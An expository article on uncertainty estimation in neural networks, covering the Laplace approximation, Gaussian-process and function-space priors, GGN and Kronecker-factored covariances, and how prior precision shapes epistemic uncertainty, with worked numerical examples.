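# Function-space priors for the Laplace approximation in deep learning and their effect on epistemic uncertainty

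## Uncertainty from scarce data and the tools for estimating it

The Laplace approximation estimates how much a neural network's predictions can be trusted. It turns one trained network into a Gaussian distribution over networks. Where these networks give different predictions for the same input, the training data do not determine the answer. The method needs a prior, which describes which networks were plausible before any data were observed. Practitioners normally use a plain Gaussian prior on the network's weights, mostly because it is easy to compute with. Far from the training data, where observations provide little information, the choice of prior largely determines how uncertain the network appears to be. *FSP-LAPLACE* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) replaces the weight prior with a prior on the function the network computes, so users can directly specify that the function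 should be, for example, smooth or periodic.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a thermometer in a river logs the water temperature from hour 0 to hour 10, except between hour 3 and hour 7, when its battery is dead. The temperature follows some smooth curve, and each reading differs from it by a random instrument error with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. The task is to recover the curve.

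Around hour 2 there are enough readings to determine the curve well. A new reading there would still miss the curve by about 0.1 degrees, however many earlier readings exist. This scatter is aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the outcome that would remain even if the right function were known. Around hour 5 there are no readings, so many curves fit the data on both sides of the gap but disagree in the middle of it, and the data give no reason to prefer one. This is epistemic uncertainty, uncertainty about the right function that more data could remove. A few readings at hour 5 would reduce it without changing the instrument's scatter.

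A single probability can hide the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may put both at fifty-fifty, but a dictionary settles only the second question. The distinction matters when a system has alternatives to answering at once, such as passing the case to a person or collecting more data where it would help.

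Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that "reducible" is an imprecise term. If passing clouds cause part of the thermometer's scatter, recording cloud cover would explain that part, so the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty holds only once the inputs are fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also divide epistemic uncertainty into approximation uncertainty, which concerns which function in the chosen model class fits best, and model uncertainty, which concerns whether the class contains the right function at all. A straight line fitted to thousands of points on a curve has almost no approximation uncertainty but is still wrong. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), epistemic uncertainty in machine learning usually means uncertainty in the model's parameters after training, which leaves out uncertainty about the model class. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) point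 out in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that the field has no universally accepted formal definition.

### From a prior on weights to weight decay

Bayesian statistics treats the weights w of a network f(x, w) as unknown quantities with a probability distribution. Three terms are needed. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed data D if the weights were w. The prior p(w) is the distribution over weights before any data. The posterior is the distribution after the data, and Bayes' rule gives it up to a constant:

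p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

Training as most people know it finds one point of this distribution. Take Gaussian noise with variance σ² and give every weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/τ, where τ is the prior precision. The negative logarithm of the posterior is then, apart from a constant,

Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, w))² / (2σ²) + (τ/2) ‖w‖²

The sum is the familiar squared error, and it comes from the likelihood. The other term comes from the prior and penalizes large weights. Under gradient descent it subtracts a fixed fraction of each weight at every step, hence the name weight decay. The weights that minimize the whole expression have the highest posterior density, so they are the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. Anyone who trains with weight decay has therefore adopted a Gaussian prior, whether or not they had one in mind. (Code that averages the loss over n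 examples needs a decay coefficient of τ/n to match.)

In *Regression*, a chapter of their textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), Rasmussen and Williams work this out for linear models, where the procedure is called ridge regression. They add that the MAP estimate has no special role in Bayesian prediction, which averages over all weights in proportion to their posterior probability. For a linear model the average has an exact form. The posterior is a Gaussian whose precision matrix, the inverse of its covariance, is

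A = XXᵀ/σ² + τI

where the columns of X are the training inputs and I is the identity matrix. The variance of the prediction at an input x is xᵀA⁻¹x. Information from the data and information from the prior simply add up. If the training inputs have no component in some direction, XXᵀ contributes nothing there, and the variance in that direction stays at the prior's 1/τ. A test input that points that way gets an uncertainty that comes from the prior alone.

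No such formula exists for a deep network, whose output is not linear in its weights, so people use approximations. An ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting points, and the spread of their predictions serves as the uncertainty estimate. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes random steps through weight space, designed so that the visited weights are, in the long run, samples from the posterior. Variational inference adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution, often a Gaussian, to bring it as close as possible to the posterior. Cinquin and colleagues note that sampling can be exact in the limit of many samples but typically requires a lot of computation for large models, while variational inference and the Laplace approximation scale better. The Laplace approximation also leaves the MAP prediction unchanged.

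### Gaussian processes

All of these methods use a prior over the network's weights, which is difficult to choose because hardly anyone has beliefs about the value of any particular weight. People are more likely to have beliefs about the function being modeled. A hydrologist, for example, may well have one about how fast a river warms, and can express it with a Gaussian process (GP). A GP is a distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, which most users set to zero, and a kernel specify the GP completely. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. If k(x, x′) is high, learning the value at x′ reveals a good deal about the value at x.

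Given n noisy observations, the posterior is again a GP. Write y for the observed outcomes, K for the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and c(x) for the list of n kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs. With a zero prior mean,

posterior mean at x = c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

posterior variance at x = k(x, x) − c(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c(x)

The posterior variance of the function at x is the prior variance k(x, x) minus the reduction due to the observations. This is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The variance of a new reading at x also includes the noise variance σ², which is the aleatoric part.

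The tutorial *Introduction to Gaussian Processes* gives an example with one noise-free observation of 1.2, a prior variance of 1, and a covariance of 0.9 between the observed point and the new one. The posterior mean is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The posterior variance is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is a standard deviation of about 0.44. At a covariance of 0.95, the standard deviation falls to 0.31, so even a strong correlation with a single point leaves considerable uncertainty.

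As the new input moves away from all the data, every entry of c(x) shrinks toward zero under most common kernels, and so does the subtracted term. The GP's predictive mean and variance therefore return to the prior mean and prior variance k(x, x) that the user specified.

The variance formula does not include the outcomes y. For a fixed kernel, the error bars therefore depend on where the readings were taken but not on their values, so a surprising reading does not widen them.

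### What the kernel assumes

The most widely used kernel is the radial basis function or RBF kernel, also called the squared exponential:

k(x, x′) = a² exp(−r² / (2ℓ²)), where r is the distance between x and x′

The amplitude a sets how far the function strays from its mean, and the length scale ℓ sets how quickly it varies. Functions drawn from this GP have derivatives of every order. In the chapter *Covariance Functions*, Rasmussen and Williams report Michael Stein's objection that such smoothness is unrealistic for many physical processes. Stein recommended the Matérn family, which has an extra parameter ν that controls roughness. A function from this family has k derivatives (in the mean-square sense) exactly when ν is greater than k. At ν = 1/2 the kernel is a² exp(−r/ℓ), and its functions are continuous but not differentiable. As ν grows, the family approaches the RBF kernel, and beyond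 about ν = 7/2 it is hard to distinguish the two using finite, noisy data.

A periodic kernel measures distance around a circle. For a period p it has the form

k(x, x′) = a² exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/p) / ℓ²)

so that two inputs a whole number of periods apart have the same function value. Sums and products of kernels are again kernels, which allows a slow trend plus a yearly cycle, for example.

The river log shows how much rides on the choice. Keep only the two readings at the edges of the gap, at hours 3 and 7, and set the prior standard deviation of the curve to 1 degree and the noise to 0.1. The variance formula gives these uncertainties for the middle of the gap:

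| Kernel | Standard deviation at hour 5 (degrees) |
|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 hour | 0.98 |
| Matérn with ν = 1/2, length scale 4 hours | 0.68 |
| RBF, length scale 4 hours | 0.19 |
| Periodic, period 2 hours | 0.07 |

Every row uses the same two readings. With a length scale of one hour, the readings barely constrain a point two hours away, and the uncertainty is nearly back at the prior's 1 degree. With a length scale of four hours, the smoothness assumption is enough to constrain the curve between the readings, though much less tightly if the kernel allows jagged curves. Under the periodic kernel, hour 5 is a whole period from both readings, so they count as two direct measurements of it, and the uncertainty is close to 0.1/√2. The same holds at hour 101, because the kernel treats times any whole number of periods apart as equivalent. If the river's temperature does not repeat every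 two hours, the 0.07 is far too low, and the two readings could not reveal the error.

The kernel also affects how much of the variation counts as noise. In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams generated data from a GP with length scale 1 and noise 0.1, then fitted the data with the length scale fixed at wrong values and the other settings free. At 0.3 the fitted noise dropped to 0.00005, because a very wiggly function can pass through every point. At 3 it rose to 0.89, because a slowly varying function can't follow the real variation, which is then counted as noise. The usual safeguard is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed outcomes averaged over all functions in the prior. In this example it was clearly higher for the true settings. The tutorial *Gaussian Process Inference* describes the common routine: choose the kernel's settings by maximizing the marginal likelihood,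 then report the mean plus or minus two standard deviations as a 95% interval. This routine tunes the settings within a kernel family but doesn't choose the family, and Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, holds that the choice of kernel determines almost all of how a GP generalizes.

GPs are also hard to scale to large datasets, because exact computation takes time proportional to n³, where n is the number of training examples. For a robot-arm problem with 44,484 training examples, Rasmussen and Williams had to use an approximation built on a subset of 4,096. Neural networks can handle far larger datasets and learn useful features from them, which makes it attractive to combine a network with a GP prior.

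### How researchers score an uncertainty estimate

Mean squared error, the average squared distance between prediction and outcome, measures only the prediction. Expected log-likelihood also takes in the uncertainty: it is the average, over held-out test points, of the log-probability that the model gave to the true outcome. Higher is better. For a Gaussian prediction with mean m and variance s², one test point contributes

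−½ log(2πs²) − (y − m)² / (2s²)

If a prediction misses by 1, the point scores −1.4 when the stated standard deviation is 1. It scores −3.2 when the standard deviation is 10, a mild penalty for excess caution, and −48.6 when it is 0.1. A few overconfident misses can therefore dominate the average, and very large negative scores usually mean that the stated variance was far too small. Some implementations take the logarithm before averaging over the posterior and others take it after. Taking it before never gives a higher score.

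To compute a classifier's expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts its test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If predictions made with about 90% confidence are right 80% of the time, the difference for that bin is about 0.1. Lower is better, but a model with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful, since a classifier that predicts the overall class frequencies for every input can score close to zero. ECE on ordinary test data also doesn't measure how the model behaves in gaps in the training data.

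Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests that behavior more directly. The researcher mixes ordinary test inputs with a different kind, such as pictures of clothing for a network trained on handwritten digits, and checks whether an uncertainty score separates them. A common score is the entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches ln 10 ≈ 2.3 when ten classes are equally likely. Cinquin and colleagues set a single threshold, label every input that scores above it OOD, and report the share of inputs labeled correctly. That share depends on the threshold and on the ratio of OOD to ordinary inputs. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) depends on neither. It is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

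AUROC depends only on how the uncertainties are ranked, so multiplying all of them by ten would not change it. Entropy also mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so a smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 can score high even though the network has seen thousands like it. Wizgall and colleagues therefore treat OOD detection as a proxy. Good OOD detection does not show that an epistemic estimate is correct, and even a perfect estimate might not achieve it.

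## How the Laplace approximation turns a trained network into a distribution

Training finds the weights that minimize the negative log posterior. The Laplace approximation also uses the curvature at that minimum. The more steeply the negative log posterior rises as a weight moves away from its trained value, the narrower the range of plausible values for that weight.

Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced the underlying method in 1774 to approximate integrals, as Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) recount in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) credits David MacKay with the first extensive study of it for neural networks, in 1992. MacKay's networks were so small that he could compute every second derivative. The method was harder to apply to larger networks because the matrix of second derivatives grows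 with the square of the number of weights, and because predictions computed from the resulting Gaussian were often much worse than those of the trained network.

### From curvature to a Gaussian

Write L(w) for the negative log posterior and w* for the MAP estimate. A second-order Taylor expansion around w* gives

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + gᵀ(w − w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ Λ (w − w*)

where g is the gradient at w* and Λ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the middle term vanishes. The posterior density is proportional to exp(−L(w)), and therefore

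p(w | D) ≈ constant × exp(−½ (w − w*)ᵀ Λ (w − w*))

This is a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance Λ⁻¹, so Λ is the posterior precision. For a single weight, a second derivative of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a second derivative of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1.

The Hessian is the sum of a term from the training loss and a term from the prior. A Gaussian prior with precision τ contributes τI. In any direction where the training loss is flat, the loss term is zero, so the variance stays at the prior's 1/τ, as in the linear model.

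The only work beyond ordinary training is to compute and invert Λ, so one can apply the method to a finished network, even a downloaded one, as Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) emphasize in *Laplace Redux*. The derivation requires that the network was trained to a minimum with the weight decay that corresponds to τ, but in practice people often use whatever weights they have. Edeling and Coveney (2026) do so in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* and describe the result as a pragmatic local estimate around one solution. The true posterior of a network usually has many separate peaks, and a single Gaussian covers only one of them.

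### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the linearized network

Besides its size, the Hessian of the training loss has another defect. Its curvature can be negative in some directions, and if the prior's τ doesn't outweigh that, Λ⁻¹ is not a valid covariance. The cause is easy to see in a regression problem with noise variance σ². One training example (x, y) contributes

J(x)ᵀJ(x)/σ² + (f(x, w*) − y)/σ² × (second derivatives of f with respect to w)

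The Jacobian J(x) is here a row with one entry per weight. The first term can't be negative in any direction. The second can, because it contains the residual f(x, w*) − y, which may have either sign. The generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN, keeps only the first term:

G = Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ)/σ²

Using G in place of the full Hessian guarantees that Λ = G + τI is a valid precision matrix and avoids computing second derivatives of the network. In classification, J(x) has one row per class, and the factor 1/σ² becomes the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted class probabilities. This matrix is close to zero when one class has a predicted probability near 1, so training examples with such confident predictions add little precision.

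There are two ways to justify dropping the second term. Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, note that it is small when the network fits the data well, because the residuals are then close to zero. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, find this unconvincing, since a network with zero residuals on every training example has probably overfitted. They prefer to replace the network with its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights:

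f_lin(x, w) = f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*)

The linearized network's second derivatives with respect to w are zero, so the second term is zero. The network is still nonlinear in the input x, because f(x, w*) and J(x) are. The GGN can therefore be seen as the exact curvature of the linearized network, which is a slightly different model from the original. This interpretation determines how one should make predictions.

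Khan and colleagues had already proved a related result. The Gaussian with mean w* and precision G + τI is the exact posterior of a Bayesian linear regression in which J(x) takes the place of the input features and the targets are y − f(x, w*) + J(x)w*. The formulas for linear models therefore carry over. The variance of the network's output at x is

J(x) Λ⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ

and a new reading at x has the additional noise variance σ². As in a GP, the outcomes y don't appear in the formula, though here they affect the variance indirectly by way of the trained weights.

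### A worked example with two weights

An example is the model f(x, w) = w₀ + w₁x, which has intercept w₀, slope w₁ and Jacobian J(x) = (1, x). It is linear in its weights, so linearizing it changes nothing and the posterior is exact. The example uses readings at x = −1, 0 and 1, a noise variance of 0.25, and τ = 1.

Summing J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the three readings gives a matrix with 3 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The zeros arise because the readings at −1 and 1 cancel. Dividing by 0.25 gives 12 and 8, and adding τ gives 13 and 9. The output variance is then

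J(x) Λ⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ = 1/13 + x²/9

which is 0.08 at x = 0 and 1.08 at x = 3. Before any data, the variance was 1 + x², or 1 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 3. The three readings thus removed about 90% of the variance at both points, and the variance at x = 3 is larger mainly because the prior variance was larger there.

### Why sampled weights belong in the linearized network

One way to predict with a distribution over weights is to draw weight vectors from it, run the network with each one, and average the outputs. Immer and colleagues tried this with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. The MAP network classified 80.92% of the test images correctly, but the average over sampled networks was right on only 21.74%, where guessing would give 10%. When they used the same Gaussian but computed each output with f_lin, accuracy was 81.37%. On FashionMNIST, a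 set of clothing pictures, accuracy was 91.39% for the MAP network, 84.42% for the average over sampled networks, and 92.25% with f_lin.

The Gaussian is symmetric around w*, but the true posterior often isn't, so some samples are weights that the data rule out. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) makes the same point. Immer and colleagues illustrate it with a classification problem in which negative inputs belong to class 0 and positive inputs to class 1. Their model's logit, the number that the logistic function turns into a probability, is 5 tanh(wx + b). Only positive slopes w fit such data, but the Gaussian also assigns probability to negative ones.

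For example, if b = 0 and the trained slope is 1, the trained logit at x = 2 is 4.8, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99 for class 1. If a sample has the slope −0.5, the logit in the original model becomes −3.8 and the probability 0.02, so the sample confidently predicts the wrong class. In the linearized model, the logit falls only to 3.8 and the probability is still 0.98, because the logit's derivative with respect to w at the trained slope is only about 0.7. A deep network can fail in many more ways when its weights move that far, and averaging over networks that have failed makes the prediction less confident.

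The linearized network is also the consistent choice because the GGN is its curvature. A large variance in some direction means that the linearized network's parameters can move far in that direction without worsening its fit to the data, but the same move may worsen the original network's fit.

Linearization doesn't always improve on the MAP network, though. Immer and colleagues compared average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) on eight small classification datasets. The linearized predictions beat the sampled ones on all eight, but the MAP network beat both on five. Its margins were mostly small, except on a digit recognition task, where it scored 0.094 and the linearized predictions scored 0.250. The Gaussian probably added much more uncertainty there than the task warranted.

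Linearized predictions also need the Jacobian at every test input, which takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass, especially with many outputs. In regression, however, they don't require sampling, because the variance has a closed form.

### When the predictions stay the same

For regression with the linearized network, the Laplace approximation adds uncertainty without changing the mean prediction. The average of w − w* under the Gaussian is zero, so the average of f_lin(x, w) is f(x, w*), the output of the trained network. This holds for every covariance and for any τ that the user picks after training. The method can therefore widen the error bar around a bad prediction but can't correct it.

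The statement fails when the user runs sampled weights through the original network or when anything shifts the mean of the Gaussian. Immer and colleagues tested a refinement that continues to fit the linearized model after training, which generally shifts this mean. Retraining the network under a different prior, such as a GP prior, produces a different network with different predictions.

In classification, the mean logits stay the same but the probabilities do not. With two classes, the logit at a given input has a Gaussian distribution with some mean μ and variance s². The predicted probability is the average of the logistic function over that distribution. There is no exact formula for it, but a good approximation, which Daxberger and colleagues call the probit approximation, is

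probability ≈ logistic(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

For a mean logit of 2, the MAP network's probability is 0.88. If the variance is 4, the denominator is about 1.60, the logit shrinks to 1.25, and the probability falls to about 0.78. The formula can't change the sign of the logit, so the more probable class stays the same, but decisions at thresholds other than 50% can change. A doctor who acts only above 80% would act on the first probability but not on the second. The ranking of inputs can also change. An input with a logit of 1.5 and no variance has a probability of 0.82, which is below the first input's original 0.88 but above its adjusted 0.78.

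With more than two classes, even the most probable class can change. The usual extension of the probit formula divides each class's mean logit by its own √(1 + πs²/8) and then computes the class probabilities from the results. The following example compares this formula with the average it approximates for three classes, where only class B has an uncertain logit.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
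|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Variance of the logit | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability from the MAP network | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Probability averaged over the Gaussian | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Probability from the extended probit formula | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The MAP network gives A the highest probability, but averaging the probabilities puts B first, because raising B's logit increases B's probability by more than lowering the logit by the same amount decreases it. The formula instead lowers B's probability, because it shrinks an uncertain positive logit toward zero. If A's logit had the variance of 4 instead of B's, the formula would rank A last, even though averaging would rank it first.

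Class probabilities depend only on differences between logits, but the extended formula rescales each logit separately. Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) list alternatives in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, including one that uses the variances of those differences, which account for correlations between logits. Still, Daxberger and colleagues found that the extended formula generally did as well as sampling in their image experiments, though sampling was sometimes better at OOD detection. On ordinary test images, their default Laplace variant kept the accuracy of the MAP network and had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared.

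### Covariances that fit in memory

A network with a million weights is small by current standards, but its full precision matrix has 10¹² entries, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of weights. Practical versions of the method therefore simplify it. For a network with P weights, the main options are:

| Covariance | Numbers to store | What it discards |
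|---|---|---|
| Full | P² | Nothing beyond the GGN approximation |
| Kronecker-factored | a² + b² for a layer with a inputs and b outputs | Correlations between layers and some of the structure within each layer |
| Diagonal | P | All correlations between weights |
| Last layer, or another subset of S weights | At most S² | Uncertainty in all other weights |
| Subspace of d directions | About d × P | Curvature outside the subspace, or all uncertainty outside it |

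The diagonal version needs the least memory and computation of the versions that include every weight. It is exact in the two-weight example because the readings lie symmetrically around zero. If the readings are at x = 1, 2 and 3 instead, the precision matrix has 13 and 57 on the diagonal and 24 off it. The exact variance is then 0.08 at x = 2, in the middle of the data, and 0.35 at x = 0, outside them. The diagonal approximation gives 0.15 at x = 2 and 0.08 at x = 0, so its variance is lower outside the data than in the middle. The readings determine the height of the line near x = 2 quite well but leave a trade-off between intercept and slope, which a diagonal matrix can't represent. MacKay advised against diagonal approximations, and Daxberger and colleagues found them clearly worse than Kronecker-factored ones.

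Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) brought the Laplace approximation to modern networks. Hippolyt Ritter, Aleksandar Botev and David Barber adapted KFAC to the Laplace approximation in 2018 and applied it to networks that learn several tasks in sequence in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2018). KFAC treats the layers as independent of each other. Within a layer, the curvature for a single training example is a Kronecker product of two small matrices, formed by multiplying every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. One matrix comes from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. KFAC averages each matrix over the dataset separately and then takes the product, as if inputs and gradients were independent. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it stores 2 million numbers instead of 10¹².

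Ritter and colleagues added the prior precision τ to this product by adding √τ to each of the two factors, a shortcut known as damping. Suppose τ = 1 and the factors are 100 and 0 in some direction. The data contribute no curvature there, since 100 × 0 = 0, so the precision should be the prior's 1. With damping it is (100 + 1) × (0 + 1) = 101, so the variance falls from 1 to about 0.01 without any evidence from the data. Immer and colleagues argue that this shrinkage explains why Ritter and colleagues got reasonable predictions even though they ran sampled weights through the original network. That procedure reached 80.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with damping and 21.74% without it. Damping kept the samples close to the trained weights, but it made the Gaussian narrower than the stated prior implied. Using the eigenvalues of the two factors makes it possible to add the prior exactly.

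Daxberger and colleagues compared three covariances on FashionMNIST with a small convolutional network. They drew 100 samples for each prediction and used other image collections for the OOD test:

| Covariance | Expected log-likelihood | AUROC for OOD detection | Prediction time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | −0.302 | 0.832 | 29.5 |
| Kronecker-factored | −0.282 | 0.836 | 30.6 |
| Full | −0.285 | 0.876 | 62.8 |

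They conclude that KFAC performs about as well as the full matrix while needing only slightly more computing resources than the diagonal one. This holds for ordinary test images, but on OOD images KFAC was hardly better than the diagonal version, and the full matrix was ahead of both by 0.04, many times the standard error. The result comes from only one small network with three random seeds, but it suggests that the correlations KFAC drops matter most for inputs unlike the training data.

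The last-layer version treats all weights before the final layer as known. The network's output is linear in the final layer's weights, so linearization is exact and sampling those weights does little harm. Weber and colleagues fitted a sine curve with a small network and measured negative log-likelihood after tuning the prior precision and noise on that score. The last-layer version scored 0.45 with linearized predictions and 0.54 with sampled ones. With all weights uncertain and a full covariance, linearized predictions scored 0.51 and sampled ones 3.44.

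Last-layer Laplace also needs very little extra memory. For an image classifier that takes up 11 megabytes, Daxberger and colleagues report 12 megabytes for their software's default, a last-layer approximation with KFAC, and 55 megabytes for an ensemble of five networks. They also found that, on an already trained network, treating only the last layer as uncertain usually worked better than treating all layers as uncertain. The method is still used for transformers, the architecture behind language models. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (Qchohi and Rossi, 2026) applied it to a six-layer transformer that had to infer rules of modular arithmetic from examples. The transformer's epistemic uncertainty dropped sharply in the settings where it began to generalize beyond memorized cases.

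A frozen weight, however, contributes no uncertainty. Freezing the intercept in the original two-weight example makes the variance x²/9, which is zero at x = 0 even though the readings there are noisy. In a deep network, the last-layer variance depends on the input only through the features that the earlier layers compute, so an unfamiliar input gets a low variance if its features resemble those of the training data. Subnetwork Laplace, another method that Daxberger and colleagues review, selects the weights with the largest estimated variances from the whole network and freezes the rest.

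Subspace methods choose directions in weight space instead of individual weights, usually the d directions in which the GGN has the most curvature. The iterative Lanczos algorithm can find these directions using only products of the GGN with vectors, without storing the matrix in memory. Weber and colleagues leave the remaining directions at the prior variance, while Edeling and Coveney remove them. In the two-weight example with readings at −1, 0 and 1, the direction with the most curvature is the intercept, and the correct variance at x = 3 is 1.08. Keeping only the intercept direction gives 9.08 if the slope stays at its prior variance and 0.08 if the slope is removed.

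Edeling and Coveney remove the flat directions because their large number can make the intervals far too wide when sampled weights are used in the original network. But the prior determines the variance in these directions, and far from the data they can account for most of the uncertainty. Faller and Martin (2026) choose the subspace to reproduce the output covariance of the full Laplace approximation. According to Edeling and Coveney, this takes tens to hundreds of directions.

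Edeling and Coveney also propose dividing the data term of the posterior by the number of training examples. They argue mainly from coverage, the share of held-out readings that fall inside the predicted intervals. On a one-dimensional test function, linearized 95% intervals from 50 directions covered about 75% of the readings with 100 training points and about 40% with 1,000. With the rescaled posterior, three or four directions were enough to reach the target coverage on a dataset of concrete strengths with a network of about a million weights.

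The low coverage is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it appears, because the held-out readings are noisy and the linearized intervals leave out the noise variance. In the two-weight example, where the posterior is exactly right, an interval of two standard deviations of the function around the prediction at x = 0 would cover only about 67% of new readings. With more data, the function's variance shrinks and the coverage of noisy readings should fall further. The rescaling prevents this fall by making the posterior variance in the retained directions almost independent of the amount of data. That can produce useful prediction intervals, but the variance no longer measures epistemic uncertainty, which more data should reduce.

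## What a Gaussian prior on weights implies about functions

Each weight vector defines one function, so a distribution over weights implies a distribution over functions. For a linearized network with a Gaussian weight prior, the implied distribution is a GP whose kernel has a short formula. The kernel follows from the architecture, the trained weights and τ, and isn't chosen to describe plausible functions. However, under standard Laplace, which is the linearized Laplace approximation with the same independent Gaussian prior on every weight, the kernel largely determines the uncertainty far from the data.

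### The implied kernel

The linearized network f(x, w*) + J(x)(w − w*) depends on w only through J(x)w, which under the prior is a weighted sum of independent Gaussians with variance 1/τ. Its outputs at any finite set of inputs are therefore jointly Gaussian, which makes it a GP. The terms without w only shift the mean, and the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = J(x) J(x′)ᵀ / τ

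The covariance is large when the same weights influence the output at both inputs in the same direction. Scannell, Mereu and colleagues (2024), in *Function-space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning*, call this covariance function the neural tangent kernel and credit Khan and colleagues and Immer and colleagues with linking GPs to the Laplace approximation. With this kernel, the GP variance formula gives J(x)Λ⁻¹J(x)ᵀ, the same variance as the weight-space calculation. The Jacobian depends on the trained weights, so retraining the network changes the kernel. Strictly speaking, this GP is not a prior, because it depends on the data.

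The model w₀ + w₁x, with readings at x = −1, 0 and 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, needs only one more weight to show how the kernel behaves far from the data. Let the new weight w₂ multiply max(0, x − 2), which is zero up to x = 2 and then rises in a straight line. This is a rectified linear unit or ReLU, the most common nonlinearity in neural networks. The Jacobian is now (1, x, max(0, x − 2)). The new feature is zero at all three readings, so the data add no precision for w₂, whose variance stays at 1/τ. The variance of the output is

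1/(12 + τ) + x²/(8 + τ) + max(0, x − 2)²/τ

| τ | Variance at x = 1 | Variance at x = 3 | Part of the variance at x = 3 due to w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 2.08 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 11.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 101 | 100 |

Lowering τ from 1 to 0.01 hardly changes the variance at x = 1, where there is a reading, but multiplies the variance at x = 3 by almost fifty. We can't determine from the three readings which of the two variances at x = 3 is right.

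The kernel of this model also differs from the kernels that people usually choose for GPs. It is

k(x, x′) = (1 + xx′ + max(0, x − 2) max(0, x′ − 2)) / τ

Here the prior variance grows from 2/τ at x = 1 to 11/τ at x = 3 and about 19,600/τ at x = 100, whereas an RBF kernel has the same prior variance everywhere. The correlation between the function values at x = 1 and x = 100 is 0.51, and it never falls below 0.5 however far the second input moves away. Under an RBF kernel, it would fade to zero with distance. Changing τ rescales the whole kernel, which changes the amplitude but none of the correlations, and the user has no length scale or period to set.

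### Two meanings of "function-space"

Writing standard Laplace as a GP can also make it easier to compute, and papers use the term "function-space" for this as well as for a new prior. The GP formulas need a matrix with one row per training example instead of one per weight. Scannell and colleagues reduce the computation further with a small set of inducing points, inputs that stand in for the whole dataset, so that the cubic-time step depends only on the number of these points. Their method adds up the contributions of all training examples at the inducing points, whereas Immer and colleagues kept only a subset of the training data. It can also add new data without retraining the network.

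Throughout, the prior is still an independent Gaussian on the weights, so the kernel is still J(x)J(x′)ᵀ/τ. A periodic river temperature is no more plausible under the model than before. FSP-Laplace is a function-space method in the other sense, because the user replaces this kernel with one they choose.

### How people set the prior precision

People often choose τ after training, sometimes because they don't know which weight decay the network's developers used. One method is validation search, which tries several values and keeps the one with the highest log-likelihood on held-out data. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, consider this inadequate for inputs far from the data, because the held-out points lie close to the training points. In the three-weight model, the predicted variance of a new reading at x = 1,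 including the noise in the reading, is 0.44 for τ = 1 and 0.46 for τ = 0.01, so it is hard to choose between the two values from a held-out reading there. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore added a second term to the search, which rewards uncertain predictions on images of random noise. The chosen τ then depends on the kind of noise in those images and on how heavily the second term counts.

The other common method maximizes the marginal likelihood and needs no held-out data. Apart from a constant, the Laplace approximation of its logarithm for a network with P weights is

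log p(D | w*) − ½ log det(G + τI) + (P/2) log τ − (τ/2) ‖w*‖²

The first term measures how well the network fits the data, the middle two penalize a prior much wider than the posterior, and the last penalizes weights that are large relative to the prior. The method goes back to MacKay, and Alexander Immer and four co-authors made it practical for deep networks in 2021.

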